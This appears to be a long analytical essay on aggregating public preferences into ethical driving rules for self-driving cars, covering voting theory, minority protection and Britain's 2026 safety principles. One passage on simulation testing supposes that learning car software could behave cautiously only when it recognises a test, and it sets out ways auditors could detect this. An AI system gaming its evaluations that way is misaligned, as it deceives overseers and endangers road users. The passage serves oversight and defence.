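The case for majority voting is that it doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel, which we may have no good way to do. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), which discusses software that helps groups find common ground, calls such comparisons questionable.

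When the software builds a voter model, it also never observes how much Ana cares. It infers the size of her weights from how consistently she answers, because a person who wavers looks nearly indifferent. Suppose Ana answered more consistently and the software tripled both of her weights. Her ranking of every pair of options would stay the same, but her preference for the passengers would rise from 0.3 to 0.9, and the average would now favor them. Consistent voters would get more influence than hesitant ones, even if the hesitant ones cared more.

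The organizer could rescale every voter's weights to the same overall size, so that only the balance between them mattered. In this example, the two options would then be almost exactly tied. So whether the car spares three passengers or two pedestrians can depend on whether the weights are rescaled, which most voters would consider a technicality.

### One summary for 1.3 million voters

The summary model that Noothigattu and colleagues would install in cars is an average of the voters' weights:

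β̂ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

Here β₁ is the first voter's list of weights, N is the number of voters, and β̂ is the summary list. When the car faces a dilemma, it calculates a score, β̂·x, for each option x and takes the option with the highest score. With 23 features, each score requires 23 multiplications.

Ideally, the summary would have ranked the options in each possible order as often as the individual models did. If they produced a certain order 30% of the time, the summary would have too. The researchers found no straightforward way to calculate such a summary, but they proved that averaging the weights brings each option's utility as close as possible to its average utility across all the voters.

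Averaging the voters' weights loses a lot of information about disagreement. Suppose 60 voters give protecting pedestrians a weight of 2, and 40 give it a weight of −2. The average is 0.4, which indicates a mild preference for protecting pedestrians, although every voter has a strong view for or against it.

### Why the voting rules agree

The summary model still wavers a little, as a voter model does, so it gives every possible ranking of the options some probability. Noothigattu and colleagues treat these probabilities as shares of an imaginary electorate and ask which option would win under different voting rules. They consider every rule with three properties:

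- **Anonymous:** The result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot.
- **Neutral:** The rule treats all options alike. If two options trade places on every ballot, they also trade results.
- **Monotonic:** If some voters move a winning option up and change nothing else, it still wins, and no losing option becomes a winner.

Plurality and the Borda count have all three properties. So does Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise contests. The theorem says that all such rules accept the option with the highest score:

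If β̂·a ≥ β̂·b for every option b in A, then a ∈ f(π_A).

A is the set of options the car faces, π_A is the preference profile that the summary model produces for them, and f(π_A) is the set of winners under the voting rule f. An option a in f(π_A) either wins outright or ties for first place.

The proof relies on an idea called swap-dominance. Take any ranking that puts a above b, and swap the two without moving anything else. Option a swap-dominates option b if the original ranking always has at least as many supporters as the swapped one. With invented shares for the three ways of dealing with a cyclist, passing wide swap-dominates waiting:

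| Ranking with "wide" above "wait" | Share | Same ranking with the two swapped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, wait, close | 30% | Wait, wide, close | 20% |
| Wide, close, wait | 20% | Wait, close, wide | 12% |
| Close, wide, wait | 10% | Close, wait, wide | 8% |

The summary model draws each option's utility at random from its own bell curve, and all the curves have the same width. For any two values, the option with the higher average is therefore more likely to get the larger one, so it swap-dominates every option with a lower average.

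Finally, a rule with the three properties can't choose waiting and reject passing wide. Suppose one did. In each row of the table, the left-hand ranking has more supporters than the right-hand one, by 10%, 8% and 2% of the electorate. Let these surplus voters swap the two options on their ballots. Waiting has only moved up and passing wide has only moved down, so by monotonicity waiting still wins and passing wide still loses. But the left and right columns have now traded shares, which gives the original election with the two options' names exchanged. By neutrality, passing wide must now win, which is a contradiction.

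The voting rules agree under the theorem only because the summary has already averaged away the voters' disagreement, so the theorem doesn't show that the choice of rule is unimportant. In the five-voter example from the background section, plurality chose passing close and the Borda count chose passing wide, and neither option swap-dominates the other. Three voters rank close, wide, wait and nobody ranks wide, close, wait, which favors passing close. But two voters rank wide, wait, close and nobody ranks close, wait, wide, which favors passing wide. Replacing the five voters with one summary model would make the rules agree without making the voters any less divided.

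In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extend the theorem to two weaker kinds of dominance. Under pairwise majority dominance, a beats b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a. Under position dominance, a beats b if at least as many voters rank a first as rank b first, and the same holds for the top two, the top three and so on down the list.

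These can conflict. In one of their examples, the rankings of 11 voters look like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | a | b | c |
| Two | b | a | c |
| Three | b | c | a |
| Two | c | a | b |

Option a beats both b and c by six votes to five, so it wins on pairwise majorities. But b wins on positions, because five voters rank it first and nine rank it in the top two, compared with four and eight for a. When the preferences come from a model that uses bell curves or several other common distributions, both kinds of dominance pick the same option.

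Fioravanti and colleagues think this agreement helps to justify the car's choice, because a designer can appeal to the good properties of many voting rules at once. That seems too generous, because the agreement follows from the model's structure and would occur however strongly the real voters disagreed.

### When an option disappears

A car may have three options on one street and two on the next, and it would be strange if removing an unpopular option changed the choice among the others. Noothigattu and colleagues call a method stable if it prevents this. When some options drop out but at least one original winner remains, a stable method must select exactly the original winners that remain.

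The Borda count isn't stable in general, because removing a losing option can change the winner. Among the same five voters, passing wide wins and waiting comes a distant last. But if a truck is following so closely that waiting is too dangerous, only two options remain, and passing close wins by three points to two.

The summary model avoids this problem because removing a low score doesn't affect which of the remaining scores is highest. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the Borda count and Copeland's rule are stable with this model. This stability is an advantage for a car, since other road users need to predict what it will do.

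### What the tests compared

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the summary on 3,000 cases, using the Moral Machine data. For each case, they repeatedly picked a voter model at random and drew a ranking from it, then applied the Borda count to all the rankings. The summary's winner matched the Borda winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten.

These figures compare the summary with the full set of individual models, not with a vote by the people themselves. If the models predict people's choices inaccurately, the summary could match the models perfectly and still be wrong about what people would choose.

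A match doesn't mean that the majority gets its way either. With two options, the benchmark amounts to adding up the models' probabilities, as in the second row of the opening table. For Ana, Carla and Ben, the summary would match the benchmark by sparing the pedestrians, even though two of the three voters lean toward the other option.

The summary and the benchmark are most likely to differ when a few people have extreme weights. If Ana and Ben each preferred the passengers by 1 point and Carla preferred the pedestrians by 3, adding probabilities would favor the passengers by 1.68 votes to 1.32, but averaging the weights would favor the pedestrians. Adding probabilities limits Carla's influence because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas a weight can be any size.

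Noothigattu and colleagues also expect many of the errors in hurried answers to cancel out when they combine the models. But Keswani and colleagues, who interviewed people about kidney allocation, say that combined preferences can't represent a population if the individual models are inaccurate. Both can be right, because random errors mostly cancel out, but a mistake that every model shares, such as treating each second of delay as equally important, does not.

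Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a possible improvement, which is to summarize the voters with several models instead of one, each representing a group with similar views. With perhaps ten models, the car could still calculate the scores quickly, and the summary would preserve the disagreement between groups. But the theorem wouldn't apply, so the organizer would have to choose a voting rule.

### Which rule copes best with bad predictions?

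When there is more time, the organizer can skip the summary and let every model vote. The software that recommends recipients for food donations in Pittsburgh works this way. Its designers wanted a voting rule that would usually give the same result from predicted rankings as from the voters' true rankings.

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) show that the Borda count has this property and that a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities does not. They assume that each predicted ranking is the voter's true ranking with random errors, and that each additional pair in the wrong order makes a prediction less likely by a fixed factor. Under these assumptions, the software often swaps neighboring options but seldom puts a voter's favorite last.

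In the next example, 55 of 100 voters rank close, wide, wait, and the other 45 rank wide, wait, close. The models reverse two neighboring options 20% of the time, and a voter's first and last choices about 9% of the time. These are the average results:

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer close to wide | 55 | 48 |
| Borda points for wide | 145 | 132 |
| Borda points for close | 110 | 107 |
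| Borda points for wait | 45 | 61 |

Passing close has a majority in the true rankings but loses it in the predictions. Its 55 supporters rank passing wide second, so the models often reverse the two. The other 45 voters rank passing wide first and passing close last, which the models seldom get wrong. Passing close loses about 11 votes to these errors and gains only 4. The Borda count still puts the three options in the correct order, because reversing two adjacent options in a ranking changes each one's score by only one point.

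Kahng and colleagues prove that if the gap between two options' average Borda scores is large enough, the chance of reversing them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. For rules that follow pairwise majorities, they construct elections like the one above in which the majorities are large but the predicted result is likely to be wrong, however many people vote. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count made no mistakes at the three lowest error levels. At higher levels, mistakes quickly became rarer as the gap grew.

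Their result is a good reason to use the Borda count with voter models, but it assumes that the errors are random and that the models are equally accurate for everyone. If the software predicts graduates better than non-graduates, or fills gaps in every model with the same opinion, the Borda count will combine the distorted rankings, as any other rule would.

The Borda count is also easy to explain. When staff at the food charity click on a recommended recipient, they see its average position in the rankings of donors, volunteers, recipients and employees, and the features on which it stands out. A city could publish the same information for a driving policy, so cyclists could see where their group ranked it.

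Kahng and colleagues note that their question doesn't arise for the self-driving car system because its summary makes the choice of rule irrelevant, possibly with a significant loss of accuracy. But a city that votes once a year on driving policies has time to run a Borda count on every confirmed ballot. It could then install the winning policy and keep the summary model for emergencies that no policy covers.

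### How a minority fares

Averaging can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, study a population of two groups. Within each group, everyone agrees. They measure how often the minority gets its way, counting only the cases where the two groups disagree.

Suppose 70% of a city cares only about saving time and 30% cares only about cyclists' safety, with both measured on comparable scales. The majority's weights for time and safety are (1, 0), and the minority's are (0, 1). The average across voters is (0.7, 0.3), so a safer option is chosen over a faster one only if its safety gain is more than 2.3 times the time lost.

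To find out how often that happens, we can draw each list of weights as an arrow. The two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, and the average points 23.2 degrees away from the majority's arrow. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority wins 23.2/90 of the disputes, or about 26%. The general formula is:

minority's share of disputes won = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

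The minority does worse the more the groups disagree. These are the results for a minority of 30%:

| Angle between the groups | Share of all comparisons in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

All of this assumes that people report their preferences honestly. The majority can do much better by misreporting. In the 90-degree example, it could report weights of about (0.90, −0.43), pretending to dislike safety for cyclists. Averaging this with the minority's honest (0, 1) gives (0.63, 0), which gives cyclists' safety no weight. The minority then loses every dispute, and no other report would help it.

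Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins 100% of the disputes whenever there is a stable outcome, meaning a pair of reports that neither group wants to change. The majority can do this because it can always cancel out whatever the minority reports. There may be no stable outcome if the groups are almost directly opposed, especially if they are close in size. With a 30% minority, there is none once the groups are about 155 degrees apart, and each side would then keep changing its answers in response to the other.

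Real voters would find this harder because they answer questions about cases instead of entering weights, and few could work out which false answers would produce a weight of −0.43. But they wouldn't need to be precise. A motorists' club could tell its members always to choose the faster option, even when they thought the cyclist's risk was too high. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that group members don't need to conspire, as long as they know how large each group is and which way the average leans.

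Voters can still have a reason to lie under a different voting rule. In the five-voter example, passing wide beats passing close by seven points to six under the Borda count. If the three voters who prefer passing close ranked passing wide last instead of second, passing close would win with six points, ahead of waiting with five and passing wide with four. Fioravanti and colleagues acknowledge that very few voting rules prevent such lying when voters can hold any preferences, and they leave the problem open for voter models.

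Feffer and colleagues discuss two methods that do remove any incentive to lie in their two-group model. The organizer could take the median of the voters' answers for each weight separately, but the majority would then win every dispute, even if everyone was honest. Or the organizer could pick a voter at random and follow that person's preferences, in which case the minority would win 30% of the disputes on average. But if the city made one draw for the whole fleet, one person's preferences would govern every car. If each car made a new draw at every junction, cyclists couldn't predict how it would behave.

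### Giving minorities a fair share

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, look for a fixed list of weights that treats minorities better. They want a group that makes up 30% of the population to agree with at least 30% of the resulting pairwise rankings over time. The ordinary average can fail this test completely, as it does when two groups are directly opposed.

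Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which minimizes the squared angles to the voters' lists of weights rather than the squared distances, as the ordinary average does. In the 90-degree example, it points 27 degrees away from the majority instead of 23.2. The minority then wins exactly 30% of the disputes, and a safer option needs a safety gain of only about twice the extra time it takes. They prove that the angular mean always passes their test if the options are equally likely to differ in any direction.

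The test is weaker than it sounds because it includes comparisons everyone agrees on. Groups 90 degrees apart agree on half of all comparisons, so a method could pass even if a 30% minority lost every dispute. When the groups are direct opposites, with one wanting faster trips and the other slower ones, the angular mean gives a lot of weight to something neither cares about, such as how smooth the ride is. The minority gets its share of wins, but only because this irrelevant feature decides many of the disputes, much as a lottery would.

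On the Moral Machine data, the choice hardly mattered. Baharav and colleagues used 137 lists of weights, probably one for each country, and the average angle between two of them was only 20.7 degrees. The ordinary and angular means were 0.03 degrees apart. To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features that divided the voters most. The next table shows how often the worst-treated of the 137 voters then agreed with each method's rankings, worked out from the published scores:

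| Method | Agreement with the worst-treated voter |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.3% |
| Angular mean | 1.4% |
| Borda count | 3% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 22% |

The angular mean passes the test because it agrees with the single voter 1.4% of the time, and one voter in 137 is entitled to only 0.7%, but this is still a weak compromise. Proportional Sequential Borda does far better. It ranks the Borda winner first, reduces the influence of the voters who helped that option win, and repeats the process for each lower place.

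This method would suit a food charity that works down a list of recipients, but a car acts only on the top-ranked option, which is the same one an ordinary Borda count would pick. The organizer could carry the reduced influence over to the next decision, so that the minority eventually got its choice. But then the room a car left one cyclist would depend on how it had treated the previous one.

For driving rules, letting minorities block policies they find intolerable seems more promising than giving them a share of the wins. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, propose methods that decide which options society should accept at all. Each voter ranks the options and also marks which ones are acceptable. Under a method called the disapproval veto core, a group that makes up a share s of the voters can block an option if two conditions hold:

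- Every member of the group finds the option unacceptable.
- The members all prefer the same set of other options to it, and that set contains more than 1 − s of the full list.

Suppose a city is choosing among ten driving policies, and 30% of the voters are cyclists who all rank the policies the same way. They can block a policy if they all prefer the same eight others to it, so they can rule out their two least favorite policies whatever everyone else thinks.

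This protects minorities but allows policies that hardly anybody likes if their opponents disagree about what they would prefer instead. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a variant called the approval-weighted veto core, which divides the size of the blocking group by the number of voters who approve of the option, not by the whole electorate. If the other 70% all approve of a policy, the cyclists' blocking power is 30/70, or 43%, and they can rule out any of their bottom four policies. The variant also blocks every policy that fewer than half the voters approve of.

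A city could use this method to draw up a shortlist and then hold a Borda count. Unlike the legal limits the city sets beforehand, these vetoes come from the ballots, so they can protect groups that no constitution mentions. They also protect any minority that votes together, including one that wants to drive fast. Because a group can block only a share of the list, whoever writes the list can weaken that power. If five of the ten policies were slight variations on passing close, the cyclists couldn't block them all. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are honest, though someone could gain blocking power by calling a tolerable policy unacceptable.

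### One rule for the world or one for each country?

The organizer also has to decide whose votes to combine. A single worldwide rule would save carmakers money and let travelers know what to expect from a car abroad. Keswani and colleagues mention uniform application as one attraction of combining preferences.

The Moral Machine data offer some support for a worldwide rule. If options differed equally in every direction, two countries whose weights are 20.7 degrees apart would agree on about 88% of comparisons, and even the two lists of weights furthest apart, at 53.5 degrees, would give the same answer on about 70%. Dong and colleagues treated 137 countries as voters in 60 simulated elections, each with 100 randomly generated policies. Every election had at least one policy that all the countries approved of. But these approvals were inferred from the weights rather than recorded from votes,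 in some elections by counting a fixed share of each country's highest-ranked policies as approved.

National averages also hide disagreement within countries. These averages come from website users, mostly young men, who may be more alike across countries than the general populations are.

A worldwide average also needs a way to weight countries. If every Moral Machine user counts equally, the country with the most respondents has over 4,000 times the influence of the one with the fewest. If every country counts equally, as in the studies by Baharav and Dong, one person in Luxembourg has as much influence as about 2,000 people in India. Weighting by population would avoid both problems, but a few large countries would dominate the result.

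National rules would let more people live with a policy they support. Imagine two countries of equal size. In one, 80% want cars to pass cyclists widely, and in the other only 30% do. Passing wide wins a joint vote with 55%, so 45% of all voters get a rule they opposed. If each country votes separately, the first requires wide passing and the second doesn't, and only 25% of voters are on the losing side.

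Some of these differences seem to be real. Feffer and colleagues cite a study by Pugnetti and Schläpfer, who found that people in Switzerland had different preferences about the ethics of self-driving cars than people in other countries. Streets differ too, and a passing distance that works on a wide American road could stop traffic in an old Italian town.

National rules are also fairer to the people at risk. How a car passes cyclists in Zagreb mostly affects people in Zagreb, and it's hard to see why voters in Texas should have a say. Cars already have to follow different speed limits and drive on different sides of the road in different countries, so the software could load a new set of weights at the border. The fairness argument also supports letting cities choose their own rules, at least for everyday matters such as passing distances, although a car that changed its behavior in every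 suburb would be hard for other drivers to predict.

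## Turning the result into driving rules and checking them

Suppose the residents in the earlier survey example chose the slower rule, with trips 3 minutes longer on average and 15 serious injuries a year among pedestrians and cyclists. A car can't follow that choice directly, because it describes a year of traffic and the car has to choose a path at each moment. The city could translate the result into weights for the car's path planner, a legal standard, or a test that every vehicle must pass.

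| Form | Invented example | Who works out the details |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | w₂ must be 0.4 times w₁ | The city |
| Legal standard | Cars must not endanger cyclists merely to save time | The company, and later a regulator or court |
| Test | Cars must leave cyclists 1.5 meters in 98% of 5,000 simulated passes | The city writes the test, and the company decides how to pass it |

Setting weights is the most direct method. Engineers would simulate a year of traffic with many different weights until they found a set that produced roughly the delay and injuries on the ballot. But a weight's effect depends on the planner that uses it. If one company's software estimates the risk to cyclists as twice what another's does, the same weights will make the two cars drive differently. A car driven by a single large neural network may not have a separate weight like w₂ that engineers can set.

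A legal standard applies to every design and to situations nobody foresaw, as traffic law already does. But the company's engineers still have to decide how much danger to accept to save a minute, which the public was supposed to decide. A test is more precise and leaves companies free to choose how they build the car, but it covers only the situations it includes. The city would probably do best to write the outcome voters chose into law, use tests to check whether cars achieve it, and let companies set the weights.

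### Who answers for a death

Imagine that a robotaxi crosses the center line to give a cyclist more room and kills an oncoming driver. The driver's family can't sue everyone who voted for the rule, and voters shouldn't be liable anyway, any more than they are for deaths on a road whose speed limit they supported. Who should answer depends on what went wrong:

- **The car broke the rule.** If it misjudged the oncoming car's speed, for example, the company is responsible.
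- **The rule was based on bad estimates.** If the city's engineers badly underestimated the danger of crossing the line, the city should answer for that and correct the rule.
- **Everything worked as planned.** The death is then part of the risk that voters accepted. Nobody was careless, but the family has paid for a benefit that everyone else enjoys, so there is a good case for compensating them from a fund or insurance without proof of fault.

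The form of the rule affects how easily a company can shift the blame for a crash. If the city dictated the weights, the company could blame those weights almost every time. If the city required a test instead, a company that passed could point to its certificate. A legal standard leaves the company with the most responsibility, because the company chooses how to comply.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each authorized vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal. The government can also license operators to detect and deal with problems on journeys with nobody in charge on board. A person who sits ready to take over is generally not guilty of an offense for how the car drives itself. The transport secretary can suspend a vehicle's authorization if it commits a traffic offense or no longer drives safely. A company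 would struggle to escape these duties by arguing that the public had approved the safety standard.

### Britain's statement of safety principles

The same Act has produced the closest real example of a government asking the public how self-driving cars should behave. The transport secretary cannot authorize any vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in force for judging whether vehicles drive safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make roads safer overall. The transport secretary must consult organizations representing the industry, road users and road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement.

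The government opened a consultation on a draft on 17 June 2026 and closed it in September. Anyone could respond, with no technical expertise required. The ten principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) say that self-driving vehicles should:

1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules.
2. Stay under control at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards.
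4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably and signal clearly.
6. Improve road safety for everyone, which includes avoiding a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive themselves only within the limits of their design.
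10. Suit the place where they operate. Any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

The last principle helps explain why "careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver's record, which includes the crashes of people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

Some people wanted an even higher standard. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful" driving, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. In a survey described in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% of people were willing to use a self-driving car as safe as a careful and competent driver. That share rose to 56.5% for a slightly safer car and fell to 3.7% for a slightly less safe one.

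The Department for Transport kept the standard at "equivalent" for three reasons. Nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, a draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same words, and extra requirements might delay cars that could save lives. The last reason is a serious one and resembles Bonnefon and colleagues' warning about delay. But if people won't ride in the cars, that would also delay the benefits.

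The department left out several suggested principles. It thought that the ability to drive without human monitoring was already implied, and that other parts of the regulations could deal better with cybersecurity and explainability (whether people can understand why the car acted as it did). It also left seat belts, passengers' wellbeing, software updates and cooperation with crash investigators to those other rules. However, explainability matters a lot to anyone who wants to know how a car trades one person's safety against another's.

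### What 84 people thought of the standard

Before drafting the principles, the government paid for workshops on the phrase "careful and competent". The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six of them, with 84 participants in Leicester, Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately in each place. They watched a video about self-driving cars, questioned an expert, discussed casualty figures, sorted driving scenarios, and compared different kinds of safety evidence. They completed surveys before and after.

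The share of participants who considered the standard reasonable rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards, while the share who weren't sure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%. Many still found the wording vague, and some wanted to add "considerate" or "common sense". Participants found it much easier to describe good driving, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space, than to say what casualty rate would be acceptable.

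Most of the drivers thought most people already drove carefully and competently, but none of the Leicester non-drivers thought so. An organizer who recruited only drivers would have missed this difference.

Participants didn't want companies to set their own standards or judge their own performance. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification and 16 chose real-world results such as injury figures.

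The rise in support is less impressive than it looks. The workshops included a chart that placed "careful and competent" well above the average driver, and the researchers acknowledge that the chart may have won more support than the words alone would have. It was fair to explain what the government meant, but people who read only the law won't see the chart. The earlier research on "equal treatment" found that support can depend heavily on such explanations. The researchers also say their sample doesn't represent the country.

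### Does the British public decide?

The public can comment on the principles, but the transport secretary writes them and Parliament decides whether to approve them. This is ordinary representative government, in which voters can remove the people responsible. But a consultation has the same weakness as the Moral Machine, because the respondents choose themselves. An earlier call for evidence, in 2025, drew 80 responses, only 15 of them from individuals. According to the Department for Transport's summary, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), 11 came from safety and road-user groups, 9 from insurers, 7 from developers or manufacturers, and none from disability groups. A few respondents asked for more democratic scrutiny.

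Nobody directly asked the public how to divide risk. The workshops' research questions were about what careful and competent driving means and how to demonstrate it. Leicester's drivers came closest to the subject when they listed managing "moral decisions" among the things a self-driving car would have to do. The consultation asked whether the principles give "sufficient protection for all road users", so respondents could raise the issue, but they weren't offered a choice between ways of dividing risk.

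Principle 6 is the closest to a rule about dividing risk, but it leaves most of the question unanswered. In the earlier statistical trolley problem, program A made passengers and cyclists much safer, while program B gave almost all the benefit to passengers but still made cyclists slightly safer. Both programs therefore seem to satisfy the principle, though cyclists would surely want a say in which one the cars use.

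Britain is perhaps halfway to the society-in-the-loop system that Rahwan proposes. It has a public standard, a role for Parliament and a duty to report on the cars' performance every year. It could go further by asking a representative sample of the public to make choices like the one between programs A and B.

The principles aren't final. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government planned to submit the statement for approval in 2027. The government may also use the principles when deciding which incidents to investigate and how to punish companies. ITS UK, a transport industry body, supported the draft in its September *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government doesn't appear to have published its own response by early December.

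### Moral weights from 89 people

A Dutch research team has tried to turn people's moral trade-offs into numbers, which the British consultation didn't do. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, published in December 2025, Gros, Kester and colleagues recruited 89 people on a university campus, 78% of them students. After attention checks, they analyzed the answers of 87. Each participant judged 24 scenarios, choosing one of two actions by the car, or neither. The options differed in six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, whether the car broke the law, and environmental damage.

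The resulting model works in two stages. If one option threatens at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the car takes the less harmful one, whatever the other attributes are. If both options fall in the same group, it adds up weights for all six attributes and picks the higher total. These are some of the estimated weights, where a lower number makes an option less attractive:

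| Outcome | Serious injury or death | Minor injury or none |
|---|---|---|
| Victim suffers severe trauma | −1.54 | −1.99 |
| Victim bore no responsibility | −1.89 | −0.72 |
| Victim is a child | −1.30 | −0.80 |
| Car commits a severe traffic violation | −1.87 | −0.99 |
| Major environmental damage | −0.60 | −1.00 |

Suppose nobody faces more than a minor injury. Option A keeps the car within the law (0.02) but leaves someone with severe trauma (−1.99), for a total of −1.97. Option B involves running a red light (−0.99) but causes only moderate distress (−0.53), for a total of −1.52. If everything else is equal, the model predicts that a participant would choose B with this probability:

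P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−1.52 + 1.97)) = 61%

A city shouldn't install these weights, partly because some make little sense as moral principles. In the more serious cases, a minor traffic violation counted against an option more than a moderate one did (−1.71 against −1.24). Many of the estimates were also so closely correlated that their effects were hard to separate. Gros and colleagues removed or merged some of them, and the simplified model predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing.

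The participants often disagreed. Their agreement scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Only 8% of participants traveled mainly by car. The model also gives weight to the victim's age, which the German rules described earlier would forbid. Gros and colleagues present the model as a first step, not a complete ethical system for cars.

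Their plan for revising the weights is more useful than the weights. They call it a socio-technological feedback loop. People would watch simulated decisions, learn which attributes produced them, and say whether they agreed. Researchers would then change the model, while regulators checked it against the law and engineers reported problems from the road. This could show that a weight that sounded reasonable in a survey leads to driving people dislike. The team hasn't run the loop yet. When it does, it should show some participants the decisions without the explanations, since a persuasive explanation could lead people to approve a bad decision.

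### Testing the cars in simulation

Auditors can work out what trade-off a car makes without reading its code. In the earlier cyclist example, passing wide cut the average gap in risk by 2 compared with passing close. If w₂ is 0.4 times w₁, and comfort and time are equal, the car should accept up to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of extra average risk for that reduction. The auditors can raise or lower everyone's risk on the wide path by the same amount, rerun the simulation, and repeat until the car switches paths. If it switches at 0.5 instead of 0.8, it is driving as if w₂ were 0.25 times w₁.

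This works only if the auditors and the car estimate risk in the same way. If they don't, the auditors can measure things that need no risk model, such as how many meters of space the car leaves and how many seconds it waits.

A bigger problem is that software may behave well only during the test. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had put a "defeat device" in its diesel cars, software that turned the pollution controls fully on when it recognized an official emissions test and cut them back on the road. Some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A robotaxi company could similarly program its cars to leave cyclists 2 meters in the city's simulator and 1 meter in traffic, since passing closer would make trips faster and attract customers.

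With software that learns, this could happen without anyone intending it. Simulated streets look slightly different from real ones. If engineers keep retraining the software until it passes, it may learn to be cautious only on streets that look simulated, and an inspector would find no suspicious line of code.

The city can make the test harder to recognize by keeping some scenarios secret, changing them often, and using altered recordings of real trips. It should also check the cars in conditions their software doesn't recognize as a test. Researchers helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and inspectors could hail robotaxis anonymously or ride bicycles fitted with distance sensors. Suppose a fleet leaves cyclists enough room in 98% of simulated passes but only 80% of 500 real ones. The difference is far too large to be chance, though narrow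 streets might explain it. Inspectors could check this by recreating those 500 passes in the simulator.

### Checking the results on real roads

Even if the tests are honest, the city needs crash records to find out whether injuries have fallen as promised, and those accumulate slowly. If the new rule is expected to lead to 15 serious injuries a year among pedestrians and cyclists, chance alone could easily produce anything from 8 to 23, so a single year with 22 wouldn't prove that the cars had broken the rule. Over five years, the yearly average should fall between about 12 and 18.

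The Department for Transport rejected a numerical safety target partly because early British fleets will be too small to provide enough data. Suppose careful drivers seriously injured someone once every 10 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without a serious injury before we could be 95% confident that it was safer. Checking how risk is divided takes much more data than checking the total. If one in ten of those injuries were to cyclists, the fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without seriously injuring a cyclist before we could be as confident that it was safer for them.

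Large fleets can provide some of this data. The department cites Waymo's own research, which covered 56.7 million miles in the United States up to January 2025. It reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. Regulators could require every company to publish figures for each group, including passengers.

In the meantime, the city can monitor events that happen more often. A fleet might pass cyclists thousands of times a day, so a change in passing distance would show up within days of a software update. According to the Department for Transport, most respondents who discussed incident reporting in the 2025 call for evidence wanted companies to report near misses. Some worried that companies would hide minor incidents, and others pointed out that the government would first have to define a near miss. Cyclists and pedestrians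 could also report incidents, since a car may not register one that frightened them.

### When to ask again

The British Act sets no date for reviewing the principles. The transport secretary may revise them after another consultation, and the new version takes effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament objects. Both Houses must vote to approve the first version, but a later, weaker version could take effect without a vote.

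The government has asked the public about self-driving cars before. Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* describes workshops with more than 150 people in five places in late 2018. The workshops on "careful and competent" driving came about seven years later, and in that time the technology went from trials to a commercial service in many American cities. In September 2026, researchers at King's College London won a grant for another study of public trust, according to the college's *School for Government awarded grant to study public trust in automated vehicles* (2026).

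People's views will probably change as the cars become familiar. Participants in the 2026 workshops expected to demand less proof of safety once the cars were in use. Rahwan points out that technology can change what society finds acceptable, as smartphones did with privacy. Someone who rides in a robotaxi every day may come to accept driving that still frightens pedestrians, so the city should report riders' and pedestrians' answers separately.

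A yearly vote would catch such changes early, but changing how the cars drive that often could make them hard for other road users to predict. Some changes in the result would also come from people wavering on close questions. The city could vote every year and require a new policy to win twice in a row before the companies install it. If the forecasts on the ballot turn out to be badly wrong, the city shouldn't wait for the next vote to reconsider the policy. Residents who accepted 3 extra minutes per trip to prevent 15 serious injuries might have chosen differently if they had known the delay would be 6 minutes.
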